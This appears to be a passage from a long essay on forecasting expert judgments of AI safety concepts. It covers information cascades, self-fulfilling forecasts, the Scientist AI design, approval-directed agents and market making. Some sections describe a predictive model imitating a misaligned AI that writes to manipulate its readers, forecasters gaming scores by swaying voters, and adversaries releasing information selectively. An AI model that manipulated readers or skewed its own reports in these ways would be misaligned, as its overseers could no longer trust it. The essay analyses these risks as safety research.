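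Ethan Perez made the most accurate prediction of Shah's final forecast. He assumed that Shah wouldn't change his forecast much, then adjusted Shah's original probabilities based on how many comments each side had and how many votes those comments received. His success shows how a forecaster can predict an expert well by mostly assuming that the expert's views won't change.

The contest ended with Shah's revised forecast, so it didn't test whether anyone had predicted the field correctly. Later surveys can't settle that exactly, because the question imagined Shah himself interviewing the top 2,000 AI researchers every year and judging their answers. His standard for understanding also depended on the safety community's views. In 2020 he would not have required researchers to know about inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system pursues the goal its developers trained it for,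 because the community hadn't yet agreed on how important it was. A back-test could include the question of whether the community would come to agree.

Ought imagined that in real use Shah would examine the arguments in depth one time in ten, and otherwise skim them and adopt the predicted view as his own. The in-depth checks would catch forecasts that had drifted from his judgment. But if his judgment had a blind spot, accurate forecasts would reproduce it, and nine times out of ten he would adopt them without a close look.

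### Protecting unfamiliar approaches

Reporting separate forecasts for each school of thought would make some of this bias visible. Suppose ten of the twelve panelists work with utility functions and each have a 15% chance of approving the category-theoretic definition, while the other two each have a 70% chance. The average is 24%, which hides the split. The 70% could reflect only loyalty to a favourite method, so approval from outside the school is more informative. Forecasts for small schools will be less reliable because there are fewer judgments to learn from.

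Forecasting the distribution of ratings also helps. A definition that all twelve experts rate 40 out of 100 has the same mean rating as one that three experts rate 100 and nine rate 20. The divisive definition is probably the better choice for a small research grant, because three experts see merit in it and can explain what it is. It is a worse choice for a system that a company is about to deploy, where the nine experts' objections matter more.

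Funders can also reserve some money for proposals with low forecasts. In the earlier example, the unfamiliar approach began with 20% of proposals and fell to 3% after five rounds. If the funder gives it 10% of the money and allocates the rest by forecast, its share of proposals rises towards 30%, because the projects funded from the reserve generate new proposals that compete for the remaining money. If only half of the reserve reaches the unfamiliar approach, its share settles at about 13%.

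If the funder chooses the reserved projects at random from the low scorers, it can also estimate how often the forecasts lead it to reject good work, though this takes many projects. If twenty of them all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%. The funder also needs a measure of success other than predicted approval, because the reserved projects would fail by that measure, having already scored low on it. It could, for example, count a project as successful if the project finds a flaw in an established definition and the definition's supporters acknowledge the flaw.

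## Herding and forecasts that change the judgments they predict

A forecast can change a verdict within hours if researchers see it before they vote, whereas funding decisions take years to change what a field believes. The query about shutdown instructability therefore specifies that each of the twelve researchers works alone and sees no forecast. Otherwise, the panel may herd, meaning that experts move toward a known or predicted majority view instead of reporting their own assessment.

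### Information cascades

People can herd even when none of them is careless or timid. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) imagines 100 people choosing between two restaurants, A and B. They all start out thinking A has a 51% chance of being better. Each then gets a private hint, and the hints are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the hints favour B, but the one person whose hint favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's hint cancels out the first person's, which leaves the slight initial lean toward A, so she goes there too. She would have done so whatever her hint was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All 100 end up at A, although their hints together make it practically certain that B is better.

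In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) named this pattern an informational cascade. A person is in a cascade when their best choice no longer depends on their own information. The three authors' examples include a journal referee who learns that another journal has already rejected the paper and sensibly leans toward rejecting it.

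Suppose the twelve researchers vote publicly, one after another, on whether a definition of corrigibility is adequate. Yes and no are equally likely to be correct at first, and each researcher's own reading of the papers points to the correct answer two times in three, independently of the others. A researcher who finds the evidence tied follows their own reading. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, analyse this version of the model:

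- The first researcher votes according to their own reading, so everyone else can infer what it was.
- The second does the same. If their reading conflicts with the first vote, the two cancel out and the tie rule applies.
- If the first two split, the third is in the same position as the first. If both voted yes, the third votes yes even with a reading of no, because two readings against one still make yes correct with probability 2/3.
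- The fourth therefore learns nothing from the third's vote and follows the first two as well, as does everyone afterwards.

Two successive researchers both get the right answer with probability 4/9, both get the wrong one with probability 1/9, and split with probability 4/9. A split starts the process again, so the chance that the cascade settles on the right answer is

(4/9) / (4/9 + 1/9) = 4/5.

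One cascade in five is wrong, no matter how many researchers follow it. On average, only 3.6 researchers vote according to their own reading before a cascade starts. If the researchers shared their readings instead of only their votes, twelve of them would reach the right answer about 88% of the time, and a hundred would reach it more than 99.9% of the time.

It is still sensible for each researcher to follow the others, because a researcher judging alone would be right only 67% of the time. But the resulting vote can mislead readers. If the first two researchers vote yes and the other ten follow, the vote is 12–0, but the odds that yes is correct are only 4 to 1, or 80%. A reader who assumed the twelve votes were independent would put the odds at 4,096 to 1.

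More cascades go wrong if tied researchers flip a coin, as in the 1992 version of the model. The share rises to two in seven, because the second yes may have been a coin flip.

### A forecast as the first vote

A published forecast can act like a vote cast before all the others. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed in 1992 that if the first person to decide is even slightly better informed than the rest, everyone else follows. Suppose a forecast favours the right answer 70% of the time, its errors are independent of the researchers', and the researchers know this. Each researcher then defers to the forecast, so the panel is right 70% of the time instead of the 80% or so it would reach by voting in sequence without it. The panel's vote will seem to confirm the forecast perfectly, but it adds no evidence.

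They also prove that releasing public information before the first decision can leave some people worse off, because it makes the early decisions less informative to those who come later. Once a cascade has begun, new public information only helps, and even a little can break the cascade, because the cascade rests on what a few people knew. In a version where private signals are right 75% of the time, the 1,000th person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time without public information. An average of one public signal raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%. So a counterexample can still help a lot after most researchers have made up their minds, while a noisy forecast published at the start can do harm.

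More detailed answers, such as probabilities, also help. After two yes votes, a researcher whose own reading of the papers favours no will report 67%, while one whose reading favours yes will report 89%. The next person can tell the two apart, so no cascade forms. But Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their 2021 review that this fails if many different beliefs lead to the same answer. For example, if everyone on the panel avoids going above 75%, then once the earlier answers favour yes strongly enough, they will all say 75% whatever their own reading is.

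### Reputational herding

People in a cascade vote for the answer they consider more likely, whereas people in reputational herding vote against their own view because they fear being the only one to disagree. Banerjee contrasts the restaurant model with one by Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in which people are paid for convincing a superior that they are right. A manager in their model may copy the previous manager to look competent.

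For example, suppose a researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that the definition is flawed, and expects all her colleagues to approve it. If dissenting and being right would raise her standing by 1, dissenting and being wrong would lower it by 3, and agreeing would leave it unchanged, then dissent has an expected value of

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6.

She approves the definition and would object only if she were more than 75% sure of the flaw. If she sees a forecast that 95% of her colleagues will approve, she learns before any of them has voted that she would be nearly alone in objecting. If the forecast were public, reciprocal scoring would add to the pressure to conform, because everyone would have an obvious number to match.

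Herding driven by reputation and herding driven by cascades need different remedies. A secret ballot protects a dissenter's reputation, but a running tally of anonymous votes can still start a cascade. *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2001), a review of financial markets, also treats the two as separate effects. They also react differently to news. Bikhchandani and colleagues argue that conformity maintained by sanctions grows more robust as more people join, whereas a cascade stays fragile. A near-unanimous opinion was therefore probably a cascade if one modest new argument reverses it, while a reversal after a switch to secret ballots suggests that researchers were probably worried about their reputations.

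### Experiments on social influence

In the best-known experiment on seeing other people's answers, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 people to estimate the numerical answers to factual questions five times in a row (*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, 2011). Between rounds, some participants saw the average of the others' answers, some saw all the answers, and a control group saw neither.

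The groups started out accurate as a whole, but seeing other people's answers made individual estimates more alike without reducing the group's collective error. It also left the truth nearer the edge of the range of estimates, so the range became a worse guide for an outsider. People grew more confident without becoming more accurate.

The second effect can especially mislead anyone reading a panel's ratings. Suppose a definition deserves 30 out of 100, and independent ratings run from 20 to 80. If influence narrows them to between 40 and 60, the panel will appear to agree on a range that excludes the right answer.

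A later paper, *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), disputes the general lesson. It models people as randomly moving particles that attract one another, and the model reproduces the results of an earlier experiment. In the model, influence can help or harm, depending on how diverse and accurate the group was initially. The paper calls the question of whether the net effect is good or bad "ill-defined".

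The effect of sharing judgments also depends on who influences whom. *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) reports an online experiment with more than 1,300 people. When everyone had a similar number of contacts, sharing estimates made groups more accurate, even as their members' views converged. When one well-connected person dominated, groups were more likely to become less accurate. A forecast that every researcher sees could have a similar influence to that person's, so it may do more harm than the same researchers sharing their judgments in pairs.

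All these experiments used questions with known answers, and participants usually saw numbers without reasons. Researchers judging a definition can read a colleague's argument and check it, which gives them a better reason to change their minds.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast that moves opinion is also one of the causes of the result it predicts. Suppose that when researchers see a forecast f of the share who will endorse a definition, the share who do endorse it is

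S(f) = 0.6 + 0.6(f − 0.5).

If the organisers publish a neutral forecast of 0.5, 60% of researchers endorse the definition. If they then publish 0.6 to a similar group, 66% endorse it, and publishing 0.66 raises the share to about 70%. Only a forecast of 0.75 satisfies f = S(f) and so comes true. That forecast will have no error, but 15 of the 75 percentage points will be there because researchers saw 0.75 instead of 0.5.

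More generally, if a is the share that endorses after a neutral forecast and b is how strongly opinion follows the forecast, with b below 1, the self-consistent forecast is

f = 0.5 + (a − 0.5) / (1 − b).

When b is 0.6, publishing the forecast multiplies the panel's distance from an even split by 2.5, so a slight lean against a definition (45% in favour) becomes a clear rejection (37.5%). If researchers instead react against forecasts, so that b is −0.6, the original 60% shrinks to about 56%.

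This also means that an honest forecast no longer always gets the best expected Brier score. Suppose the organisers score f on whether one researcher, chosen at random, endorses the definition. The forecaster can then improve the expected score by making the vote less uncertain. The self-consistent forecast of 0.75 has an expected score of 0.1875. A forecast of 1 raises endorsement to 90% and has an expected score of 0.10, which is better because lower scores are better, even though the forecast is 10 percentage points too high. Consequence-invariant training is supposed to prevent the Scientist AI's Predictor from having this incentive, but a model trained on the results of its own published forecasts would have it.

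Two papers from 1954 showed that a public forecast can be accurate even when people react to it, provided that the reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a jump in the outcome. Some people had argued that such reactions would always make the forecast wrong. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* considered social and economic predictions. Herbert Simon's *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* considered elections, where voters might flock to the predicted winner or rally to the predicted loser.

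When the outcome is a share, it can't be below 0 or above 1. So S(f) − f is zero or positive if the organisers publish 0, and zero or negative if they publish 1. If S is continuous, the difference must be zero for at least one forecast from 0 to 1, and that forecast will be correct if published.

This proves that a self-consistent forecast exists, but a forecaster can find it only by knowing how people will react. Reactions may also not be continuous. Suppose researchers tend to go against the predicted majority, so that 60% endorse the definition after any forecast below 0.5 and 40% after any other forecast. Then no published forecast can be right.

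There can also be several self-consistent forecasts. Suppose researchers ignore small differences but follow a clear majority, so that 20% endorse the definition after any forecast below 0.4 and 80% endorse it after any forecast above 0.6, with the share rising linearly in between. Forecasts of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 would then all come true. The middle one is unstable, since publishing 0.52 instead would produce a share of 0.56, but 0.2 and 0.8 are stable. The definition itself doesn't determine which of them the panel ends up at.

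### The choice among consistent forecasts

The Scientist AI design separates the prediction of these effects from the decision about what to publish. Bengio and colleagues treat the published forecast as a variable that someone sets from outside. Ordinarily, learning that somebody has published a forecast of 0.8 would be evidence that researchers already liked the definition. Setting the forecast to 0.8 by intervention removes that inference and leaves only the effect of publication on later events. The Predictor can therefore say what would happen after each possible forecast, and has a single well-defined answer for each. A forecast q is self-consistent if

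q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)),

where Q is the Predictor's own probability and Q̃ is the one it releases. In the example, y could be the statement that a randomly chosen panelist will endorse the definition.

The Predictor needs examples of such effects to learn them. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up toy situations in which a prediction affects its own outcome and adding the results to the training data. For expert panels, organisers could show different forecasts to different researchers and record their votes.

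The Scaffold, which is ordinary code around the Predictor, selects q. It has to use explicit criteria that people can audit. If several forecasts are consistent, it may select the one with the lowest predicted risk of an outcome that the designers have marked as harmful. If none is consistent, it can publish the forecast with the smallest gap between q and the predicted result. It can also withhold the forecast.

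This keeps the choice out of the Predictor, but someone still has to write the criteria, and when the forecast is of expert opinion, those criteria partly determine the verdict. Forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 would each be accurate if published, so accuracy gives no reason to choose between them. If the designers' list of harms includes a company deploying an unsafe system because experts endorsed its definition of corrigibility, the code would probably publish 0.2, and 80% of the panel would reject the definition. That may be prudent, but the designers would have influenced the verdict, and outsiders would see only an accurate forecast of expert opinion. A company whose product relies on the definition would have reason to write a different list, and an audit can show which rule the code followed but not whether the rule was fair.

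The company whose definition is under judgment shouldn't set the rule. The researchers on the panel have a better claim to set it, provided they agree on the rule before they know which definitions they will judge. But when the consistent forecasts are as far apart as 0.2 and 0.8, it is better to publish none of them before the vote.

Such a policy could use a comparison the system already makes. Before releasing an answer, the system estimates how much the release would raise the risk of harm compared with giving no answer. It could also estimate how much releasing a forecast would change the panel's opinions. If the Predictor estimates that 58% of the panel would endorse the definition without seeing a forecast and 75% would after seeing one, the organisers could treat the 17-point difference as too much influence and delay the release.

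### Sealed and counterfactual forecasts

Organisers can avoid most of these problems by sealing the forecast until the panel has voted. To prove that nobody changes it, they can publish its cryptographic fingerprint, which reveals nothing about the number but lets anyone check it later. The forecast then can't affect the vote, so forecasters don't need to look for a self-consistent number. The experiment with Elizabeth Van Nostrand used a similar rule.

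Sealing is harder to enforce if the panelists can use the same model, because any of them could generate the forecast themselves. It also protects only the current vote. Once the organisers reveal a few dozen forecasts, researchers will learn what the model tends to predict, and the forecasts will enter the written record that shapes later opinion. If there will be no vote, the decision-makers need to see the forecast now, but they can still keep it from researchers who may later judge the same question.

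If researchers will see the forecast, the organisers should collect independent answers first. Suppose seven of the twelve approve the definition on their own, and nine do after seeing a forecast of 0.75. The organisers should report both results and score the forecast against the seven. The two-vote increase roughly measures the forecast's influence, though some researchers might have changed their minds anyway, and others may have stuck to their first answer because they had already committed to it.

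A cleaner method is to show the forecast to a random half of the panel and compare approval between the halves. With six people in each half and opinion about evenly divided, the difference has a standard error of 29 percentage points, so we learn almost nothing from one question. Averaged over 100 questions, the standard error falls to about 3 points if the answers are independent.

The organisers could instead ask what the experts would say if nobody published a forecast. In the notation above, this is the Predictor's answer after an intervention that sets Q̃ to "no prediction". A forecaster can answer this question without finding a self-consistent number. But publishing the answer makes the condition that nobody published a forecast false. Suppose 60% would endorse the definition with no forecast, and the organisers publish that figure. By the earlier formula, 66% will then endorse it.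 The forecast was right for the case with no published forecast, but a reader who compares it with the vote will think it was six points off.

Random withholding makes such forecasts checkable. The forecaster predicts how researchers would vote on 1,000 questions if its forecasts weren't published. The organisers then publish 900 of the forecasts, withhold 100 chosen at random, and score only the withheld ones. This also removes the reward for exaggeration, because a forecast can't improve its score by influencing voters who haven't seen it. The withholding has to be random because, if the system withholds forecasts only when it expects them to have a large influence, researchers can learn something from the fact that a forecast is missing.

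Votes cast while a forecast is withheld get harder to interpret as forecasts become routine. Researchers who have seen hundreds of forecasts may guess the withheld one, in which case their votes no longer show what the field would think if there were no forecasts.

### Discussion that improves judgment

Researchers may agree after talking to each other because one of them found a counterexample and convinced the rest, not because they herded. In TASTE, discussion seems to have helped the researchers who were confident afterward.

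Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018) tested this on a larger scale in *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds*. They asked an audience of 5,180 people questions such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is, first individually and then in groups of five that had to agree on an answer. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. The groups didn't see one another's answers, so errors in one discussion couldn't spread to the rest.

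A panel of twelve could use the same arrangement. Its members would first answer alone, then discuss the definition in three groups of four. The organisers would circulate each group's arguments to the others but keep the votes and any forecast hidden until everyone had given a final answer. Researchers would see the arguments that a cascade hides, without learning which side has more votes.

The organisers can test whether arguments or the majority changed people's opinions by showing the arguments, with names and votes removed, to a new group of people who don't already know the votes. Suppose discussion raises approval from five of the twelve to nine. If the new group's approval rises by a similar amount after reading the arguments, the arguments probably persuaded the first group too. If it barely changes, some of the four who changed their minds may only have followed the others.

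## Forecasting what better-informed experts would conclude

A secret ballot can stop researchers from copying each other's judgments, but those judgments still won't account for a counterexample that none of them has found. One response is to forecast the judgments of an idealised panel, a hypothetical group of experts with more time, evidence or skill than any existing group. The Predictor would then estimate how the twelve researchers would judge shutdown instructability if they had worked on it for a year and seen every good objection. Such a forecast could draw on things the Predictor has worked out and the researchers haven't.

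### What to add to the panel

Thinking time is the simplest thing to add, and there is some data on its effects. *Predicting Slow Judgment* (Evans) reports a pilot in which paid online workers answered each question four times, with more time for each answer. From the first answer to the last, accuracy rose from 59% to 79% on rough calculations and from 56% to 65% on political statements. People also became more confident, and on the political statements they became overconfident, so their squared error tended to get worse. Most of them used much less time than they were given. On the political statements, even the most accurate fifth stopped improving after about 200 seconds.

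The pilot's workers weren't specialists and had at most nine minutes, so the pilot shows little about what a researcher would conclude after 1,000 hours. But it suggests that a query about more hours should specify how the researchers would spend them. The closest data on a specialist come from Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who spent three extra hours on each of two historical claims and barely changed her answers.

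Evidence is easier to study, because organisers can show a new counterexample to a random half of a panel and compare the two halves. But more evidence doesn't always bring a panel closer to the fully informed answer. In an example from *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026), an event has a 10% chance of happening. One piece of evidence raises this to 40%, and a second lowers it to 20%. Someone who has seen only the first piece is further from 20% than someone who has seen neither. A panel that reads the objection about the agent that cures cancer, but not the best reply to it, could be in the same position.

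The closest data on how experts respond to opposing arguments come from discussions, such as the meetings in which Cooper and colleagues' raters narrowed most of their large disagreements. Those raters heard only the arguments that a few colleagues thought of. Nobody has shown a panel every argument that would change its members' minds, and it is hard to see how anyone could know they had found them all.

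Mathematical skill seems to affect how much people gain from extra time. In Evans's pilot, squared error fell with time only on the calculations, and only for the more accurate participants. Organisers can add mathematicians to a real panel or give the existing members proofs. A proof helps with the question it answers, but it doesn't give researchers the skill to notice what other theorems they need.

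Career incentives are the hardest to remove. Organisers could measure the effect of reputation by having a random half of the panel vote anonymously and the rest under their own names. But careers also influence what people know. Someone who has spent ten years on utility functions has probably read more objections to rival approaches than to their own, and voting anonymously won't change that. The study of eminent scientists' deaths is a kind of natural experiment on incentives, but it measured what outsiders chose to work on, not their judgments. To predict what researchers would think if career incentives had never influenced them, a forecaster would have to imagine that they had worked on and read different things.

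### Conditioning and intervening

A question about "researchers who have spent 1,000 hours on this definition" could be about the people who chose to spend that long on it (conditioning on expertise) or about what ordinary researchers would think if someone gave them the time to do so (intervening on expertise).

Suppose that 20 out of 100 researchers like a definition on first reading. Ten of those 20 go on to spend 1,000 hours on it, but only two of the other 80 do. After that much work, people who liked it at first have a 70% chance of approving it, and the others have a 25% chance. Then

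P(approve | 1,000 hours) = (10 × 0.70 + 2 × 0.25) / 12 ≈ 0.63

P(approve | do(1,000 hours)) = 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.34.

The specialists would approve the definition, but a typical panel with the same experience would reject it. Both forecasts are correct, though the one for the specialists mostly reflects who becomes a specialist. The calculation for the typical panel assumes that only first impressions affect both who puts in the hours and what they conclude. If people with better mathematical training are also more likely to persist, a forecaster has to adjust for that too.

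Ordinary language models tend to give the first kind of answer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) explains that a model treats a prompt as an observation and infers what probably led to it. For example, if people find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was probably there yesterday. In another of the paper's examples, Hubinger moves away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to be near his family, while one with the information that he grew up there might infer an earthquake. Similarly, a prompt about a researcher who spent 1,000 hours on a definition suggests that the definition was interesting enough to deserve that time.

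Bengio and colleagues designed the Scientist AI's Predictor to answer questions about interventions as well, so a user could ask for the second number directly. The answer's accuracy would be limited by how well the Predictor models causes, and there is very little data on researchers who were assigned to study a definition. At LEAP's pay rate for experts, paying twelve people for 1,000 hours each would cost about $2.7 million. Forty hours each would cost about $109,000, so a few experiments of that size are feasible.

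A description of the intervention also needs to include how the researchers get the time, because that may affect their conclusions. A researcher whose employer orders her to study a definition she considers hopeless may spend the year building a case against it, while one with a generous grant may grow fond of it. Random assignment removes the bias from who volunteers, but it doesn't show whether people's views changed over the 1,000 hours because they learned something or because they got used to the definition.

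### Approval-directed agents

Several proposals in AI safety already rely on predicting the judgments of better-informed people. In 2014 Paul Christiano described an approval-directed agent, Arthur, overseen by a human, Hugh. For each action it could take, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give if he considered the action at length. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Each estimate is in effect the answer to a surrogate query about an idealised one-person panel.

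Arthur can do no better than Hugh's judgment allows. In chess, it would play the moves Hugh would consider good, even if it could find better ones. Christiano thought this limit was worth accepting because mistakes in the design would probably make Arthur unhelpful rather than hostile. Hugh could also approve a switch to a better-informed overseer as Arthur became more capable.

The rating scale affects how well forecasts account for unlikely disasters. Suppose a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and Hugh knows whether it will. If he gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a safe detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. A forecast of a yes-or-no verdict has the same weakness. A 99% chance that experts would approve a definition of corrigibility doesn't indicate how much harm the definition would do in the other 1% of cases.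 Hugh can fix this by rating disastrous actions much lower than slightly wasteful ones, and a panel could rate definitions the same way.

Christiano also worried about asking what Hugh would say after thinking for a very long time, because Hugh's priorities might change or he might become convinced that he was living in a simulation. Asking what Hugh would say after a few hours at a desk under normal conditions is safer, but it leaves him with most of his ordinary blind spots. If Arthur searches through enough actions, it will find some that Hugh would rate highly by mistake, as happens when a developer picks the highest forecast out of thousands.

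### Indirect normativity

Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for approaches that specify an AI system's values by describing how to work them out. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to write such a description precisely enough that a computer could in principle run it. The calculation relies on the judgments of hypothetical people in conditions very unlike real life and would take an enormous amount of time. Christiano didn't consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI. He claimed only that it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

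One unsolved problem is whether any real system could reason about the result of a calculation that it can't run. Another is that the hypothetical people might develop strange social pressures or lose touch with the concerns they started with. An outsider who noticed would want to overrule them, which is awkward if their conclusions are supposed to define what is good.

*Indirect decision theory* applies the same idea to a conceptual question. It defines a possible world's value as how good the author would judge that world to be "after an idealized process of reflection", then argues that people can also delegate understanding decision theory to AI. This is close to asking what an idealised panel would conclude about corrigibility. In both cases, someone still has to choose the process of reflection, and that choice may be as contested as the original question.

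### Market making

Evan Hubinger's 2020 proposal, *AI safety via market making*, is more specific about how a judge should become better informed. It trains two models together with a human judge. On a yes-or-no question, the procedure works like this:

- The first model predicts the probability that the judge will give once the procedure is over.
- The second model, the adversary, writes an argument intended to move that prediction as far as possible in either direction.
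- The first model makes a new prediction that takes the argument into account, and the two steps repeat until the predictions stop changing.
- The judge reads all the arguments and gives a final probability. Training rewards the first model for predictions close to that probability, and the adversary for the size of each change it caused.

For example, the first model might start with a prediction of 0.80 on whether shutdown instructability is acceptable. The adversary's description of the agent that cures cancer and manipulates people lowers the prediction to 0.45. Its next argument, that this manipulation does no harm, raises it to 0.60. A third argument lowers it to 0.58, and no further argument changes it. With enough training, the first model should predict about 0.58 immediately, because it has learned to anticipate the arguments' overall effect. The developers then use the first model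 without the adversary.

The proposal's name comes from an analogy with a prediction market. If traders could profit by making an event more or less likely, a stable price would indicate that no available action could still move the price. In the proposal, arguments take the place of those actions, and a stable prediction is supposed to approximate reflective equilibrium, the state in which further arguments no longer change the judge's mind.

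For this to work, the adversary must maximize only the reward from its current step. Otherwise it could release its information in small pieces to collect more reward. Letting the adversary question its earlier versions also helps, because it can then earn reward for exposing a lie that worked before. But *AI safety via market making* acknowledges that false arguments may still convince the judge more than true ones. Exposing lies would do little to counter an appealing but wrong objection that the adversary makes sincerely.

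A commenter on the proposal raised another problem. Suppose the task is to add a long list of numbers, and each argument can mention only two of them. In a debate between two AI systems, the judge can trace the disagreement to a single addition, so a short transcript is enough. In market making, the judge has to reach the answer from the arguments alone, which takes about as many arguments as there are numbers. Hubinger replied that the judge could rely on the first model's answers for each half of the list, provided that the model had already learned to add shorter lists. But this works only if the question has simpler versions, and it isn't obvious what a simpler version of "Is this definition adequate?" would be.

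Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh extend market making to questions with more than two answers. They also show why a judge needs to see more than one round of information. In their example about the 10% event, a seller whose pay depends on how much the information seems to have helped earns the most by disclosing the first piece and hiding the second. In market making, an adversary has a reason to reveal the second piece at the next step, because it moves the prediction again. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe their own mechanism as still imperfect.

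In another of their examples, somebody chooses between raw legumes, rice and boiled legumes. The person can read a warning that legumes are toxic, a warning that rice is unhealthy, and a third message explaining that boiling removes the toxins. If they use the third message only to decide which warnings to read, and no longer have it when choosing a meal, the best they can do is eat the rice. The remedy is to keep the whole chain of information until the final decision. A panel judging a definition should likewise read the replies to objections, and not just a list of objections that someone else has filtered using those replies.

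*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies market making to groups of language models, which trade by presenting evidence and updating a shared probability. It treats the price they settle on as their collective belief about the ground truth. On a conceptual question, a stable price might only mean that the models had run out of arguments to persuade one another.

### Conditions that suggest an AI author

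Hubinger and colleagues propose using a predictive model to imitate people doing alignment research under favourable conditions. In their first attempt, they gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it generated text saying that no single solution exists. When they added "ARC Technical Report" to the title (ARC is a research organisation), it generated text saying that the report presented a full solution. The new title changed what sort of document the model was imitating, but they couldn't tell whether the result was the best the model could produce.

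They also warn that an unusual condition can lead a model to imitate an AI system. In 1990, a model given a description of an exceptionally strong game of chess should have guessed that exceptional people played it, but by 2022 it should have guessed a computer. An idealised panel may be so impressive that the model likewise attributes its work to an AI system. Suppose a prompt describes twelve researchers who settled every question about corrigibility in a month. If the model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to people managing this and 1 in 1,000 to a hidden AI system producing a convincing imitation, the odds are ten to one that it will imitate the AI system.

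This would be dangerous if the imagined system were misaligned, because the model might write what such a system would write to manipulate its readers. The model could do this without being especially intelligent or having seen any examples, as long as it had learned that such systems might exist.

Hubinger and colleagues consider several remedies, and each has a gap:

- The prompt could describe a world where AI progress has stalled, for example because a disaster destroyed the chip factories. But if the model suspects that a powerful AI system already exists, it may also suspect that system of faking the evidence.
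- Developers could train only on text from before AI systems became capable, which would leave out a lot of useful data.
- They could remove AI-written text from the training data, although a manipulative AI system could get people to write what it wanted.
- They could split the research into many short tasks that people might plausibly complete. The results can't safely go back into the next prompt, because a year's research that appears overnight is even less believable than a year's research in a year.
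- They could ask for less, and keep every request within what people could plausibly produce.

The last remedy implies that an idealised panel should be believable, such as twelve researchers with an extra forty hours rather than twelve with perfect knowledge.

A surrogate query to the Scientist AI is partly protected from this problem, because the answer is a number and can't contain a persuasive argument. Intervening also helps, since the Predictor doesn't have to infer how the researchers got their extra time. But a forecast of what researchers will think in 2040 may still be a forecast of what AI systems will have persuaded them to think. And if a user asks for the reasons behind the number, the answer will be text, which can contain a persuasive argument.

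### Ideal advisers in ethics

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the views of better-informed people can settle a question. According to ideal-adviser theories, what is good for you depends on what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of you would want. In Peter Railton's version, your good is what that adviser would want you to want, given your actual situation and limitations.

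David Sobel objected in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that no single adviser could properly compare all the lives you might lead. A person can appreciate some lives only by living them, and living one changes how the next one seems. Some lives, such as a sheltered one in a traditional religious community, depend on knowing little about the alternatives. Sobel also suggested that an adviser who knew vastly more than you might regard your ordinary life the way people regard life after severe brain damage, and conclude that you would be better off dead.

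Connie Rosati questioned the authority of a fully informed adviser in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). She argued that anyone who could take in so much information would need very different capacities and perhaps a different character, so it is unclear why you should care what this person wants.

These objections have less force when the question has a factual answer, such as whether an agent that satisfies the definition could learn to avoid shutdown. The panel's verdict on such a question is only evidence, whereas in ethics the adviser's preferences are supposed to make something good. The panel therefore doesn't need to share the researcher's character, and the best idealisation is whichever one makes the panel most reliable.

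Sobel's worry about order partly carries over. Rereading a paper is easier than reliving a life, but someone who learns utility theory first may find it natural to judge every later definition by its theorems. Organisers can test this by giving the same papers to different people in different orders. Ignorance is also occasionally useful, since people who have studied the definition for 1,000 hours are the wrong people to ask whether engineers would misread it.

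A very well-informed panel might also reject every current definition, much as Sobel's adviser might dismiss every ordinary life. The forecasts would then all be close to zero and wouldn't help a researcher who had to pick one definition. Following Railton's version, the researcher could instead ask which definition the panel would recommend to researchers who know only what people know now.

Rosati's objection matters most when the verdict depends on the panel's standards, as it may when the question is whether helpful manipulation is acceptable. If 1,000 hours of study made researchers stop caring about manipulation, a user could reasonably wonder whether the researchers had learned something or their values had just changed.

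### Different ways of reflecting

Carlsmith discusses this problem in an essay on what it would take for AI systems to do "human-like philosophy". Philosophers often start with a concept that people apply easily to familiar cases, then work out how to extend it to unfamiliar ones. An AI system has to do something similar when it meets situations unlike its training data. There may be no objectively correct way to extend a concept, but people may still care a lot about extending it their own way. For example, people may disagree even after careful reflection about whether medical experiments on pigs are acceptable, because they extend the same moral ideas differently.

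Manipulation is Carlsmith's main example of a concept that AI systems may need to extend well early on. Advanced systems will be able to influence people in ways people don't understand, so somebody has to decide which of those ways are manipulative. What counts as manipulation is also the part of the shutdown instructability question that proofs and test cases leave open.

Carlsmith doesn't think every conceptual question is like this. Different alien species would plausibly converge on similar methods for judging whether a new technology is safe, because there are facts for those methods to get right, but they might not converge on ethics. In philosophy, people can observe where a consensus forms, but that consensus may be wrong, and Carlsmith thinks it feels much less like ground truth.

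Two panels with equal skill could study the same papers for the same number of hours and still reach different verdicts. Suppose the members of one panel start with the view that manipulation is wrong in itself, and the members of the other think it is wrong only when it harms someone. After a year of study, the first panel's average credence that shutdown instructability is acceptable might be 0.15 and the second panel's 0.80. If the panels are the same size, the overall average is about 0.48, which is far from both panels' averages. Carlsmith compares the question of whose philosophy an AI system should follow to the more familiar question of whose values it should have.

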